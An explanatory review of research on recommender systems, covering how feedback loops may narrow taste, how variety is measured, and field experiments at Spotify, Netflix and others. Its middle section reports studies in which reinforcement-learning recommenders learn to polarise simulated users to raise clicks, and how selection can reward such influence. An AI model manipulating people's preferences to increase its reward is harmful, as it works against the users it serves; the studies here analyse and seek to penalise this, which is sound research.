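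Knight analyses two kinds of curator, which could be software or people. The first understands how familiarity affects people's responses but looks only a short way ahead. Services usually run tests for weeks or months, but a taste for a new genre can take years to develop. This curator therefore gives up on unfamiliar work too soon, even though it is right about how people respond.

The second curator mistakes familiarity for quality. It rates a new style as bad when listeners ignore it and a familiar style as good when they play it, even though its own choices created much of that familiarity. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator's beliefs are false, but its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps making the same choices, because those choices never expose listeners to the music that would prove it wrong.

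Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this second curator's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The curator can also get stuck in what Knight calls straddling, alternating between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one. It shows the mediocre item just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre, and never learns that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again.

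Knight checked the mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials and found that moderate prediction errors raised long-run enjoyment. The errors gave listeners a break from overplayed items and enough exposure to unfamiliar ones to grow to like them. The benefit was clearer with three or more items. Too much error made listeners worse off because the recommendations then contained too little information about what they liked. A bigger catalogue can make the original problem worse, because the curator has more familiar material to rotate while good unfamiliar work stays hidden.

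This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that small errors speed up the narrowing of interests. The results differ because exposure has different effects in the two models. In Jiang and colleagues' model, an accidental recommendation may start another runaway interest, while in Knight's it also interrupts a habit that was becoming dull.

Errors help in Knight's model only because the curator is short-sighted or wrong about familiarity. A service that looked years ahead and tracked how familiar each style had become could choose when to introduce something new. Salvador (2026) makes the related point in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform can add variety on purpose, and reports that Spotify tested a podcast recommender designed to do this. In the best results, discovery of unfamiliar podcasts rose 14.3% and listening outside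 people's usual habits rose 5.4%. Spotify has also tested using early signals to estimate whether someone will still be following a new podcast two months later. Two months is a longer horizon than a click, but short compared with the years over which Knight expects tastes to form.

Knight's main historical example is hip-hop. DJ Kool Herc played his sister's party in the Bronx in 1973, and the genre took decades to become the best-selling music in America. Knight suggests that if a recommender had controlled all music discovery in 1978, it would have tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans, measured low engagement and dropped it. That may be right, but by his own account human gatekeepers were slow too, and black radio stations avoided it for years after the first hit. Hip-hop survived because people could hear it at parties. The example supports having several routes to an audience more than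 it supports preferring human curators to software.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on subscribers. It predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will make narrower recommendations and bore listeners sooner than human editors do. This can be tested, but a full test would have to follow listeners for years.

### Learning what you like from similar songs

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, describe how choices can stay narrow even though taste never changes. In their model, a person has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She infers them from how much she enjoys the things she consumes, each of which is a bundle of several goods or attributes.

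Suppose every jazz song Anna hears is also sad. If she enjoys them, she can't tell whether she likes jazz, sadness or both. Another hundred sad jazz songs won't help, because they all give her the same information. To find out, she needs to hear a cheerful jazz song or a sad folk song.

In the model, Anna learns her tastes as if she were running a regression on her listening history. Her enjoyment of each song is the sum of what its attributes are worth to her, plus random noise with variance σ². If she hears nine sad jazz songs and one cheerful jazz song, her estimate of how much she likes jazz has a variance of σ², because only the cheerful song separates jazz from sadness. If the ten songs are instead five cheerful jazz songs and five sad folk songs, the variance falls to σ²/5. Adding ten more sad jazz songs to the first set would leave the variance at σ².

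Wrong beliefs can also survive because they cancel out. If Anna overrates jazz by one point and underrates sadness by one point, she will enjoy a sad jazz song exactly as much as she expected, so she has no reason to revise either belief. Della Lena and colleagues show that a company that knew her errors could choose bundles that keep them in place while she goes on buying.

The company can slow a consumer's learning without knowing her errors. If it uses only the record of which goods she has consumed together, it slows her learning most by offering more of the goods that are already most common and most closely connected in that record. Della Lena and colleagues link this to recommenders' tendency to favour popular items. The company speeds up her learning most by offering combinations that break the usual pattern.

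A service that did this for Anna might play her cheerful jazz, even though sad jazz had the higher predicted rating. This is a stronger argument for variety than a general wish for people to broaden their tastes, because the unusual song also helps her find out what she already likes. The argument assumes that she can't or won't look for that song herself, and that she remembers and compares past songs roughly as a regression would, but both assumptions may be false for real listeners.

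### Listening elsewhere and pushing back

Anna also hears music from friends, films and the radio. Chaney and colleagues allow for this by mixing new items in with the recommended ones, but the models in which tastes grow ever more extreme have no such outside source. The table shows how much difference an outside source can make in the two-genre example. Each case starts from p = 0.60, and the table gives the level towards which Anna's taste eventually moves.

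| Assumption | Eventual taste for genre A |
|---|---|
| The original example, with taste following exposure | 1.00 |
| Taste is fixed | 0.60 |
| A quarter of what she hears comes from elsewhere, split evenly between the genres | 0.85 |
| Half of what she hears comes from elsewhere, split evenly | 0.50 |
| Each round, an equally strong pull draws her back towards her original taste | 0.75 |

These examples assume that the outside music is evenly split between genres, which may understate the narrowing. If Anna's friends also like genre A, their influence will narrow her taste further. Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, argue that a model has to combine exposure, social influence, gatekeepers and algorithms to explain why some countries keep a varied musical culture and others don't.

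Narrow tastes can also develop without any recommender. McCain (1978) showed that if people cultivate a taste by consuming something, a population can divide into fans and non-fans. In a field experiment on the Chinese app WeChat, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users preferred redundant, less diverse articles whether friends or an algorithm had selected them. A recommender that learns from such choices may be reproducing a preference users already had.

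But people also explore on their own. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people repeatedly choose between musical styles and report their satisfaction. The model that best fitted their choices included boredom and random exploration that declined over time. People explored more at first when the styles were unfamiliar, and they never stopped exploring completely. This supports Knight's assumption that people tire of what they hear, but suggests that listeners supply some of the randomness he wants from the recommender.

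Users can resist as well. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each time she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest one and the recommendation. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on content at 1 ends up at about 0.14. If she gradually stops clicking, her opinion returns to −1. She can also wait until she notices that she has drifted too far before clicking less, which keeps the change within a limit she sets and still lets her enjoy some of the content.

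The return to −1 happens because people in the model revert to an innate opinion when left alone. That assumption may be reasonable for a passing craze, but it is less plausible for a taste that someone has spent years acquiring. A listener who has come to love genre A may see nothing to resist.

Evidence from Netflix also counts against a simple link between accuracy and narrowness. When its recommender improved, viewing spread from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the better system getting more precise information from limited data, which makes it less dependent on popularity. But this finding is about how concentrated viewing is across people, and an individual viewer could move from hits to lesser-known titles while watching a single genre.

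## The case that a recommender can learn to change what people want

In the models of drifting taste above, nothing in the recommender's design favours the drift. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a system rewarded for clicks does best by making people more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so the system gets more clicks by making people's views more extreme. Russell presents this as something social media algorithms already do. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage, expresses surprise at the claim and asks for evidence.

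A recommender can learn to change what people want only if three conditions hold. Its goal must count a person's later responses as well as her response to the next item. Its recommendations must be able to change her preferences in a way that increases those later responses. And its learning method must be able to link the increase to the recommendations that caused it, even if the increase comes long afterwards.

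Reinforcement learning is the usual method for pursuing a goal that includes people's later behaviour. It trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions, so the system may choose actions that earn less reward now if they lead to more later.

### An example over ten rounds

Suppose Anna already likes jazz, and a service that offers it to her gets an average of 0.6 plays a round, or 6.0 over ten rounds. Dance music gets only 0.3 a round at first, but after two rounds her taste has shifted and it gets 0.8. Ten rounds of dance music therefore get 7.0 plays (2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8).

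A system that looks one round ahead compares 0.6 with 0.3 and always plays jazz. A system that plans for all ten rounds plays dance music. Both plans earn 3.0 over five rounds, so a system that plans for fewer than five gains nothing by shifting her taste.

Many systems also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) for every round of delay. Dance music still has the higher total when γ = 0.9, by 4.26 to 3.91, but jazz has the higher total when γ = 0.7, by 1.94 to 1.74.

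The second plan is better by the service's measure but worse by Anna's original taste. Dance music was then worth 0.3 a round to her, so the plan gives her 3.0 instead of 6.0. By her new taste, the last eight rounds are worth 0.8 each, and she may be glad of the change. The reward would be the same whether she had come to love a new genre or had picked up a habit she would rather have avoided.

### Polarising simulated users

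In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a system's manipulation of people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if changing someone's interests would raise the system's reward. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition also covers benign influence, such as playing someone flamenco because they would come to love it.

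They tested whether a system would find such a strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

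The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but not with the centrist, who could not be polarised in the simulation.

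The right-wing articles in the second quarter are strong evidence of planning, because a system that looked only one step ahead would not give up those clicks. But the strategy got about as many clicks as a simple alternative that recommended articles at random for the first ten rounds, then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a warning, because training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer strategy was about as good. The similar totals also suggest that a company might lose little by avoiding tampering.

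Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. Industrial systems need neural-network versions, which have no such guarantee and might never find a tampering strategy even if one exists. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real service.

### When a short-sighted system still favours influence

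A company could try to prevent tampering by making its recommender count only the user's next response. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this may not be enough. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive to change users if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning method can respond to it, and hidden otherwise. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data.

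In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now but adds 1 to its reward in the next round. A learner that optimises only for the present round should always defect, and with a standard training method it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner was still optimising only for the present round.

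Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, a version set to ignore future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the reward for having cooperated before, and the method attributed that reward to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and people use the service more if the top story interests them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so weak predictors did not benefit from the incentive. The researchers tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence.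 This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a ranker and keep the one with the best retention. Each version may optimise only for the next item, but this selection favours whatever brings people back weeks later, including changes in what they want. Choosing between a few versions is a much weaker search than training, so it is more likely to preserve an influence that arose by accident than to discover an elaborate strategy.

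### Forecasting a shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell propose that before companies deploy a recommender, they forecast how it would change people's preferences.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method starts with a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item from a list. As in collaborative filtering, an item's value to a person is the dot product of a vector for her preferences and a vector for the item, and she is more likely to choose items with higher values. The researchers then train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose. From a person's history, the network estimates her preferences at the next step, and the choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick.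 Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what people chose, and the network implicitly learns how preferences respond to what people see.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software has the recommender produce a list, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, adds the list and the choice to the person's history, and repeats. Many such runs give a distribution of future preferences. The forecast is more trustworthy if the past data come from many different recommenders, because a new one will produce histories that were not in the network's training data.

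Carroll and colleagues flag large departures from some "safe shifts", without trying to define harmful changes. Safe shifts are ways for a person's preferences to develop that the researchers consider unlikely to be a problem. In one, her preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they change as they would have if she had seen random items. The researchers call these changes "natural preference shifts" and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

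They measure a departure by scoring the same items under the preferences a recommender has induced and under the safe ones. If an item is worth 0.8 under the induced preferences and 0.3 under the safe ones, the gap is 0.5. To penalise such gaps, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of an item's values under current, starting and natural preferences. In the ten-round example, suppose Anna's taste would not have changed without the recommender. Jazz then scores 6.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 18.0 and dance music scores 7.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 13.0, so even a system that plans ahead would play jazz.

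The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They trained the network on 7,500 sequences of ten interactions each. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly and so were easier to satisfy, which meant a recommender could do better by moving other users towards those preferences. The table gives the value of the items users chose, measured in each of the three ways, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

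| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead earned the most engagement and left users with choices that were worthless by their original standards. The one that looked only one step ahead also changed what users wanted, but less. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts. It also reduced engagement, by 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but few companies would willingly accept a 30% loss.

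The penalised recommenders' higher totals are unsurprising, since they were trained to maximise that total. In a real service, users' true preferences would be unknown. To test the method under this harder condition, the researchers trained recommenders on the network's simulated users and had the network estimate the totals. It correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. A company relying on these estimates would have known which system was safer but would have badly underestimated how much the other one shifted people's preferences.

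### The trouble with an undisturbed course

Random recommendations still influence people. In the simulation, natural preferences also drifted, but in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed people. A person's starting preferences are not neutral either if years of earlier recommendations helped form them.

The standard also counts good changes against a recommender. If Anna would never have found flamenco without help, her new love of it departs from both safe courses. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and don't want a recommender to keep people's tastes fixed. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a system's incentive to change preferences, which still allows changes that happen for other reasons, such as hearing a good argument. Safe shifts therefore seem better suited to deciding which systems to examine more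 closely than to defining what is good for people.

### Strategy or by-product?

People's preferences could change a great deal without any system having learned to change them. A commenter on zdgroff's post, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation for the spread of extreme political content. People click on it, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, which makes them more extreme. The system would show it to them even if their views never changed.

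zdgroff also doubts that the incentive is strong enough to matter. One video has little effect on what a person wants, so random variation would swamp the benefit of changing her, and so would the benefit of showing her what she will click on now. Introducing her to a new channel can lead to many predictable views, but it may only have told her that the channel exists. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, replies that the line between information and preference is thin, and gives the example of opinions on abortion.

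To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli asks whether training would select the same system if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If it would, the change in people is a by-product. A more direct test would offer the system an item that gets fewer clicks but polarises the people who click it. A system that looks one step ahead would show the item only while exploring, but one that had learned Russell's strategy would keep showing it after learning how people respond.

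There is little public evidence that deployed systems behave like this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage the manipulation of political beliefs. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders seldom have the data needed to test for this behaviour.

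### How far ahead deployed rankers look

Company papers give better evidence on whether deployed systems have a goal that counts users' later behaviour, and many of these systems don't. X scores each post by the engagement it is likely to get, and according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), recommenders in the industry commonly show whatever has the highest predicted chance of brief engagement.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a recommender optimise for the longer term. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses it in a recommender called OneRec, but the main reward is a learned preference score for each pairing of user and video, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that this trains the system to match the company's ranker rather than to optimise long-term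 reward. Their own music recommender adds up likes and listening over a session, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but they tested it only on past data.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's 2019 system the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning in production, but notes that it did not run the whole recommender. One reason for caution is that converting an existing industrial system to reinforcement learning is expensive and risky, according to *RecoMind* (2025), which applies the method within sessions.

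Predicting whether someone will return is difficult because returns are delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Companies therefore use proxies, which are signals that tend to precede a return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at Pinterest, where people save images to personal collections. Pinterest added a prediction to its ranking score of whether someone will save an image and go back to it within a week. This change, which involved no planning, raised the number of active users by 0.1% in a two-month test on 24 million users.

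Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a later Pinterest system in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. It credits an image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it during the rest of the day, giving more credit for those that come sooner. It penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once.

The ranker's horizon is short, but its designers considered longer-term behaviour when they chose these signals. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. They also selected versions by their longer-term results. The first penalty for abandoned images improved results on the home feed, but the team later found that retention was worsening among less active users,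 so they changed the threshold. Outer selection of this kind revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, though at Pinterest it corrected a mistake.

Pinterest also rewards its system for widening what people engage with. When someone responds to an image outside their established interests, Pinterest doubles that image's weight in training. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The reward depends on an immediate response to something new, so it doesn't train the ranker to show images that get fewer clicks now but change people's tastes later. But Wang and colleagues chose this reward because they believe new interests bring people back.

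According to *Impatient Bandits*, one of Spotify's systems combines the usual short-term prediction with a "stickiness" model, which predicts how strong a listener's habit with an item will be. Several parts of the app were using the system when its developers published the method.

The clearest example of optimising over a long horizon is another Kuaishou system. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to estimate the future value of a viewer's relationship with a creator, from the first click to following the creator and buying virtual gifts, and adjust the creator's ranking score accordingly. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, which worked best in simulation, the tenth interaction after the present one counts for 35% as much as the present one, even if it happens months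 later. Stored logs often don't go back far enough to connect one interaction with the next, so a second model predicts the state of the relationship when the viewer and creator next interact.

In a live-streaming test from July to October 2024, revenue rose 39%, with a margin of error ranging from 13% to 60%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, weekly retention rose 0.021%, which Li and colleagues consider highly significant at that scale.

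This system has the kind of goal that Russell's claim requires, and its data include how much each viewer has watched and given, so it could learn which recommendations deepen a viewer's attachment. The results don't establish that it changed what anyone wanted, because it may only have become better at matching viewers with creators who already suited them. They also don't establish that viewers were better off. A system rewarded for return visits is rewarded whatever the reason for the visit, and people also return to a service out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out.

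## Does personalised recommendation narrow what people consume?

Models of feedback loops show how recommendations could narrow what people consume. To test this, researchers have compared what people play, watch and buy under different recommenders. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers measure variety in different ways.

### Measuring variety

Zielnicki and colleagues measured concentration on Netflix with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration, so an index of 0.25 corresponds to four titles with a quarter of the viewing each.

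The index can describe one person's listening or everyone's. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the two move in opposite directions. Suppose songs A, B, C and D each have one listener, who plays nothing else. Each person's index is 1 and the overall index is 0.25. A recommender then leads all four people to split their plays evenly between A and B. Each person's index falls to 0.5 because their listening is more varied, but the overall index rises to 0.5 because nobody plays C or D any more.

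With Shannon entropy, by contrast, a higher value means more variety. It is the sum of each category's share multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. Someone who plays only one category scores 0, an even split between two scores 0.69, and an even split between four scores 1.39.

Neither measure accounts for how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that a listener who alternates between two Beatles songs would look just as varied as one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. To distinguish these two listeners, the researchers used a vector of 40 numbers for each song, learned from more than 850 million playlists. Songs that often appear in the same playlist have vectors that are close together.

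On this map, a listener's generalist-specialist score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and their centre, which is the average of their vectors. A lower score means more varied listening. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each song has two numbers instead of 40, and Anna divides her plays equally between two jazz ballads at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The centre is (0.9, 0.3), and both ballads have a similarity of 0.95 to it, so she scores 0.95. If she replaces the second ballad with a metal track at (0, 1), the centre moves to (0.5, 0.5) and her score falls to 0.71, while her Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 0.5.

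### The diversity paradox

Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar argued in 2009 that recommenders can help each person discover more while everyone converges on the same items. Researchers now call this the diversity paradox, and the four listeners above are a small example. It can arise because a recommender that learns from past sales has the most data on popular products, so the product that is new to Anna is often one that many other people already buy.

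*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a simulation based on records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently from a mix of popular items, their own past choices and things they had never tried. The researchers varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining each one monthly.

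They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread equally over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of it falls on one. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who had relied more on recommendations had spread their plays more evenly over the artists they listened to. On Amazon, the same change in each person's purchases was slight, but purchases across all users became more concentrated. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them.

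Some recommenders concentrated purchases much more than others. On Amazon, concentration grew fastest with SpectralCF and two others. In an initial accuracy test, these three had recommended only 2% to 7% of the items, while ItemKNN, which concentrated purchases much less, had recommended 61%. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the model that came first on two of the three accuracy measures had recommended 71% of the items.

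Barlacchi and colleagues followed users and found that each person's consumption became less evenly spread month after month, however much that person relied on recommendations. They conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

That conclusion goes further than the results. Consumption also became less even among simulated users who never followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The measure, the Gini coefficient, is also a problem. It covers only items a person has already consumed, so someone who plays one song all year scores 0, the same as someone who plays a thousand songs once each. It can also rise when habits stay the same, if the counts accumulate over the whole simulation, as the paper's definition implies. Suppose Anna plays her favourite song five times every month,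 along with five new songs once each. Her Gini coefficient is 0.33 after one month and 0.49 after 24.

### Chosen and programmed listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues studied more than 100 million Spotify users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. They separated music that users chose themselves, by searching or playing their own collections and other users' playlists, from "programmed" listening, which came from personalised playlists, radio stations and Spotify's curated playlists. They then gave each paying subscriber a generalist-specialist score, a measure of variety, for each kind of listening. The vast majority listened to more varied songs when they chose for themselves.

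This compares two kinds of listening by the same person, so differences between people can't explain the result. But people may put on a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. Programmed listening also includes charts and editors' playlists, and a jazz playlist is meant to be all jazz whether software or an editor compiled it.

The researchers also compared people's listening in July 2018 and July 2019. People whose listening had become more varied used their own playlists more, and programmed music less, than people whose listening had narrowed. Here too the cause is unclear, since growing curiosity about music could lead people both to vary their listening and to make more playlists. Most people changed little, and variety scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.56, which suggests that variety is a fairly stable trait.

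Among people who listened equally often, those with varied taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with varied taste were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, a service that increases plays now by narrowing what people listen to could lose customers later. But, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, keen music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

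None of these findings is causal. The paper also reports a randomised experiment. For a week, Spotify changed how it ranked songs in seven playlists of music from different decades, for 540,000 users of its free service. Ranking songs by their closeness to each person's taste instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among people with narrow taste and by 10% among those with varied taste. The experiment measured plays and skips, not variety, so it can't show whether ranking songs this way narrows people's taste further.

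### The podcast experiment

Holtz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test how personalisation affects variety. It covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them had a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of their home page. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

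In a randomised experiment on Spotify, personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast.

The effect on variety within each person is harder to establish. Holtz and colleagues calculated the entropy of each person's streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and the result depended on whom they counted:

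| People compared | Change in entropy | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the experiment | +21.16% | Yes, but non-listeners count as zero |
| Those who streamed a podcast | −11.51% | No |
| Those who would have streamed one anyway | −11.29% | Yes, if the statistical model is right |

The first figure is positive mainly because personalisation turned more people into listeners, and anyone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero. The second leaves out non-listeners but compares different kinds of people, since personalised suggestions also attracted listeners who would have ignored the popular shows. The third deals with both problems, but nobody can observe what a person would have done in the other group, so the researchers had to estimate from people's characteristics who would have listened either way.

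The fall in entropy could also partly reflect a shift towards shows with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of it does. Spotify's categories come from tags that podcasters choose, and the researchers divided each stream evenly among a show's tags. *World's Best Parents* has four tags, so someone who has heard a single episode of it has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who has heard one episode each of a single-tag comedy and a single-tag true-crime show has an entropy of only 0.69.

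The researchers compared listeners with one another by measuring how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix. This distance rose by 5.96% with personalisation. They argue that personalisation caused the rise for the group as a whole, because a change in who listens is part of the effect.

The finding that people became more different from one another partly follows from the finding that each became more specialised. Four listeners who each spread their time equally over four categories all match the group's average. If each then listens to only one category, and no two choose the same one, they all move away from that average, even though every category still gets a quarter of the listening.

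Personalised suggestions also led people to start 10.5% more podcast streams elsewhere in the app. Among people who streamed podcasts this way, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group, though that comparison isn't causal. After the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Spotify had removed the suggestions as soon as a person streamed or followed any podcast, so the exposure was brief and is weak evidence about the effects of years of personalised listening.

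### The Netflix holdback

Netflix periodically keeps a small group of members on an old version of its recommender to measure the combined effect of its updates. Aridor and colleagues analysed one of these holdback experiments in a paper posted in August 2026 and revised in November. The experiment covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released during the test. The updates included changes to the models, new weights for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and specialised rankers for particular parts of the app. Netflix didn't design any of them to promote titles by popularity.

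The updates lowered the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. If both had started as concentrated as 100 equally popular titles, recommendations would now be as spread out as 106 such titles and plays as 101. Plays probably changed less because members also search for titles and continue series they have started.

Nearly all the gains went to moderately popular titles. The researchers ranked the catalogue by number of plays. The top 5% of titles lost share to the next 45%, and the bottom half's share hardly changed.

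To explain this, they describe a simplified recommender that tries to identify each person's favourite title and shows a hit when it can't. In an invented example, 100 of 200 viewers would most enjoy a hit, 80 a moderately popular title and 20 a niche one. Suppose the recommender identifies 60% of those who prefer the moderately popular title and 10% of those who prefer the niche one. It then shows 48 people the moderately popular title, 2 the niche title and 150 the hit. If updates raise those rates to 70% and 15%, it shows 56 people the moderately popular title, 3 the niche title and 141 the hit. The niche title gains little because few people prefer it and the system has little data on it. The pattern depends on the assumption that better technology helps moderately popular titles most. In a more detailed version of the model, that is true for most recommenders of intermediate quality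 but not for all recommenders.

On average, members with the updated recommender also watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

The extra titles were not clearly better matches. Members watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour on the first day and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the proportion of titles they watched for that long fell slightly, as did the proportion they gave a thumbs-up among titles they had watched long enough to be asked for a rating. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings didn't measurably change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the updates led people to start additional titles that they liked less than their first choices. Consistent with this, members tended to like a title less the more titles they had already played.

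The random assignment makes these effects causal, but they are the effects of improving a recommender that was already personalised, so they don't show what would happen if Netflix stopped personalising. The popularity of what people watch is also different from the variety of their tastes, and sixty days is too short for slow changes in taste to appear. All six authors worked at Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads viewing more widely. The effects are small, but they come from only two months of updates to a recommender that Netflix has been improving for two decades.

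### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

Another field experiment, published in June 2026, suggests that a personalised feed can leave out things its viewers would enjoy. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

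The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that received the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

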